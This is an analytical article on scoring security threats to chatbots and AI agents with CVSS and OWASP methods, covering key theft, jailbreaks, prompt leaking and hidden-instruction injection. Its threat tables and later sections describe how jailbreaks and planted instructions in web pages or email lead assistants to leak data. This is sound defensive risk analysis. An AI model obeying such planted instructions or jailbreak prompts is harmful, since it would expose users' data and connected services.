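The first method is version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST manages. An analyst picks values for eight properties of a flaw, and a formula turns them into a score from 0 to 10. A score is medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0.

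These are the values Moia and colleagues chose for API key theft and a typical jailbreak, with the number each contributes to the formula.

| Property | API key theft | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's location | Anywhere on the internet (0.85) | Anywhere on the internet (0.85) |
| Difficulty of the attack | High (0.44) | Low (0.77) |
| Access needed beforehand | None (0.85) | An ordinary account (0.62) |
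| Action by a victim | Needed (0.62) | Not needed (0.85) |
| Scope of the harm | Reaches other systems | Stays within the system |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low (0.22) | Low (0.22) |
| Loss of integrity | Low (0.22) | High (0.56) |
| Loss of availability | Low (0.22) | Low (0.22) |

For key theft, the first four numbers give the exploitability:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62.

The three losses combine into a single figure:

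1 − (1 − 0.22)³ = 0.525.

Because the harm reaches other systems, the impact is 7.52 × (0.525 − 0.029) = 3.73, leaving out a correction too small to matter here. The formula then adds exploitability and impact and increases the sum by 8%:

1.08 × (1.62 + 3.73) = 5.78.

*CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, explains that scores always round up to one decimal place, so key theft scores 5.8, or medium. It would have scored 5.0 if the harm had stayed within one system. The jailbreak scores 7.6, or high, with an exploitability of 2.8 and an impact of 4.7.

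### Key theft in the OWASP Risk Rating

The second method comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. An analyst scores each of 12 factors from 0 to 9. The average of the first eight is the likelihood, and the average of the other four is the technical impact. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or higher is high.

| Factor | API key theft | Jailbreak |
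|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | 9 | 6 |
| Attackers' reward | 9 | 4 |
| Few resources needed | 7 | 7 |
| Number of possible attackers | 9 | 6 |
| Ease of finding the weakness | 3 | 9 |
| Ease of exploiting it | 3 | 9 |
| How well known it is | 9 | 9 |
| Chance of going undetected | 8 | 1 |
| Likelihood | 57 / 8 = 7.1 | 51 / 8 = 6.4 |
| Loss of confidentiality | 6 | 2 |
| Loss of integrity | 3 | 9 |
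| Loss of availability | 7 | 1 |
| Difficulty of tracing the attacker | 9 | 1 |
| Impact | 25 / 4 = 6.3 | 13 / 4 = 3.3 |

Key theft is rated critical overall because its likelihood and impact are both high. The jailbreak is rated high overall because its likelihood is high but its impact is medium. Key theft only just qualifies as critical. If its impact factors added up to 23 instead of 25, their average would be 5.75 and the overall rating would drop to high.

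### Why the two methods disagree

Jailbreaks score high in CVSS because they are easy to attempt and need no action from a victim. CVSS scores do not include what the attacker gains or how hard the attacker is to trace. The OWASP method includes both factors, and they raise the score for key theft considerably because a thief can resell access anonymously. A jailbreaker is usually logged in to an account and may only want to see whether the jailbreak works.

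Those two factors alone explain the difference in OWASP labels. Without them, key theft scores 6.9 for likelihood and 5.3 for impact, the jailbreak scores 6.7 and 4.0, and both are rated high.

The researchers also rated the loss of availability from the same theft more severely in OWASP than in CVSS. They gave it 7 in the OWASP rating, which stands for extensive interruption of a system's main services, but rated it low in CVSS. Changing the CVSS rating to high raises the score from 5.8 to 7.5, almost as high as the jailbreak's. The loss of confidentiality could arguably be rated high too, since FIRST uses a stolen administrator's password as an example of a high loss. With both changes, key theft scores 8.2, more than the jailbreak.

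How the thief gets the key matters even more. The original score is for a difficult attack that requires the victim to do something, which fits a hidden instruction that takes effect when someone's chatbot reads it. Copying a key from public code is easy and requires nothing from the victim. Changing those two values and leaving the losses as they were gives a score of 8.3.

### Testing the other ratings

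Prompt leaking, in which an attacker extracts text from the context window, scores only 3.1 in CVSS but is rated high in OWASP. In their text, Moia and colleagues also use this entry for stolen chat history. The CVSS score is based on a low loss of confidentiality, which may be right for a system prompt containing rules about tone but is too low for two years of someone's conversations. Changing it to high raises the score to 5.3, or medium. The OWASP rating stays high even when the loss of confidentiality is raised from 6 to the maximum of 9.

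Some of these scores look low beside a real case. The researchers gave 3.1 to the theft of a user's data through a chatbot, but EchoLeak, a flaw that allowed such a theft, received two scores, the lower of which was 7.5. The formula produces 7.5 for an easy attack that needs no action by the victim and causes a high loss of confidentiality. A general category needn't match its worst example, but a reader who relied on the 3.1 would rank this threat near the bottom.

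The ratings are also a poor guide to which jailbreaks work. Nine methods, from simple disguises to automated search by another model, have a CVSS score of 7.6. Disguises have a high OWASP rating and automated search a medium one, because automated search takes more resources. But in Franco's tests, automated search succeeded far more often than fixed disguises.

OWASP's skill factor may be scored backwards. A contributor to OWASP's *Talk:How to value the real risk* objects that an attack anyone could carry out gets the lowest skill value, which makes it look less likely. If the jailbreak's skill value fell from 6 to 1 because beginners could do it, its likelihood would drop to 5.75 and its overall rating to medium. Key theft would stay critical after the same change. OWASP acknowledges years of debate about this factor and points readers to other methods.

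Moia and colleagues describe their scores as subjective and meant for reference, though they don't expect the scores to vary much. Comparisons between professional scorers suggest that a difference of one value is normal. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* (2025), the two US agencies agreed on 266 of 320 values for 40 flaws, an average of more than one difference per flaw. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) shows closer agreement with an AI security company, on 237 of 256 values for 32 flaws. Both comparisons covered specific faults in known software, and a whole category such as "prompt leaking" leaves much more room for interpretation.

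### A chatbot that few people use

The researchers also scored four example systems using STRIDE, a checklist whose name is made up of the initials of six types of threat.

| Type | An example with a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A thief uses the tenant's stolen session |
| Tampering | A web page plants a false memory |
| Repudiation | An intruder leaves no record because the service keeps no logs |
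| Information disclosure | A stranger reads the chat history |
| Denial of service | A thief uses up a shop's spending limit |
| Elevation of privilege | An attacker gains an administrator's powers |

The checklist helps an analyst notice missing threats, but the results depend on the system being examined. The only working chatbot among the four examples runs on the user's own device, with no tools or internet access. Impersonating its user scores 5.0, because an attacker needs the device or malware on it. The same threat scores 6.4 for a hosted application, which attackers can reach from anywhere.

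The highest score is 6.4 for the on-device chatbot, 7.1 for the hosted application and 7.5 for the agent. ChatGPT combines the chatbot's open text box with the remote servers, web access and connected tools of the application and agent. Judging a current hosted service by the chatbot's scores alone would therefore underestimate the danger.

For the on-device example, the researchers write that the score for running up a victim's bill rises because the attacker needs less access, but in their figures it falls from 6.9 to 4.8.

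### What practitioners and incident records add

OWASP also publishes a ranked list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models, and released the current edition in August (OWASP, 2026). Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the new ranking is based three-quarters on practitioners' votes and one-quarter on incident data. The project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

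The table sets five of the ten risks beside the nearest threat in the 2025 review.

| 2026 rank | Risk | Previous rank | Nearest threat in the review | CVSS | OWASP rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection, including jailbreaks | 1 | Jailbreak by pretence | 7.6 | High |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Extraction of memorised data | 5.3 | Low |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised software components | 7.5 | Critical |
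| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Running up the victim's bill | 6.9 | Critical |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Prompt leaking | 3.1 | High |

The list supports ranking prompt injection high, but the incident data does not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would miss the top ten if risks were ranked by incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if criminals rarely used the technique or victims didn't notice it, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

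Sensitive information disclosure has the best-supported rank, because both the vote and the incident data support it. The category covers more than memorised data, which helps explain why it ranks second while its nearest counterpart in the review has a low OWASP rating.

OWASP has no separate entry for stolen keys. It mentions stolen credentials under unbounded consumption, which covers attacks that make a model do expensive work at someone else's cost. That entry's rise from tenth to sixth is in line with the large bills that Google and Unit 42 reported in 2026.

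The incident data probably misses many thefts of keys and accounts. ReversingLabs reports that the data came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. A company that quietly pays the charges a thief ran up on its key has no software flaw to register, and neither does someone whose laptop had an infostealer. Account takeover also has no entry in the list of ten. The list is meant for people building applications, who can do little about malware on a customer's computer.

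### How the order changes with who is harmed

A CVSS base score measures how severe a flaw is, not how much risk it poses to a particular person or company, according to INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*. FIRST says the score does not account for the number of customers affected or the money lost. A flaw that exposes one person's entire chat history can therefore score the same as one that exposes the histories of 25 million people.

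CVSS lets the people affected adjust a score to their own situation. If the tenant with the eviction notice considers the privacy of the chat history essential, they can set the importance of confidentiality to high. This multiplies the confidentiality loss by 1.5 and raises the corrected score for stolen chat history from 5.3 to 7.1. A stranger's jailbreak of the same chatbot causes the tenant no loss, so the tenant can set all three losses to none, which lowers the jailbreak's score from 7.6 to 0.

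Taking into account both the possible damage and the evidence of real attacks, a reasonable order looks like this.

| | Private user | Company using AI models | Large chatbot provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Account takeover | Stolen API keys and cloud credentials | Jailbreaks |
| Second | Stored chats becoming public | Leaks of business or customer data | A large leak of stored chats |
| Third | Hidden instructions | Hidden instructions | Hidden instructions |
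| Last | Other people's jailbreaks | Extraction of a harmless system prompt | Theft of customers' API keys |

For a private user, account takeover ranks first because it can expose the whole history and any connected services, and criminals already trade in working sessions. Publicly exposed chats have affected more people in the known cases, but whoever finds them usually isn't looking for a particular person. The order may differ for someone who uses a small wrapper app or often shares links. Hidden instructions have no confirmed victims among the main cases, but they should rank higher for someone whose chatbot reads strangers' text and can reach their email.

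Stolen access can cost a company close to $1 million, and stolen cloud credentials may also open its databases. OWASP recommends using business impact instead of technical impact when a company has good information about the business impact. The four business factors are financial damage, reputational damage, rule violations and loss of privacy. A simple average of their scores can understate a disaster. If a thief runs up a bill that bankrupts a small shop but exposes no personal data, the scores might be 9, 1, 0 and 0. They average 2.5, so the impact is low and the overall rating only medium. OWASP lets companies give some factors more weight, and a small business should do that for financial damage.

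For a law firm or a hospital, leaked client or patient data would probably rank first. A company that has connected an assistant to all its email and documents should also rank hidden instructions higher, because one successful attack by email could expose anything the assistant can read.

Providers have the most to lose from jailbreaks. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline because of a bypass it considered minor. A leak of stored chats could be worse for a provider's users, and it ranks first for a reseller whose models can't provide dangerous information beyond what is freely available. Stolen customer keys rank last because the customer normally pays for the thief's usage, which also gives the provider less reason to prevent the theft.

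The people a jailbreak could harm most may never have used the chatbot. If someone uses its answer to build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, the standard CVSS and OWASP scores don't count the harm to the victims. FIRST excludes threats to life and property from CVSS, while OWASP suggests that a military application might add a factor for loss of life. Adding that factor at its maximum value of 9 would raise the jailbreak's average impact only from 3.3 to 4.4. The jailbreak would be rated critical only if a provider gave loss of life about four times the weight of each other impact factor.
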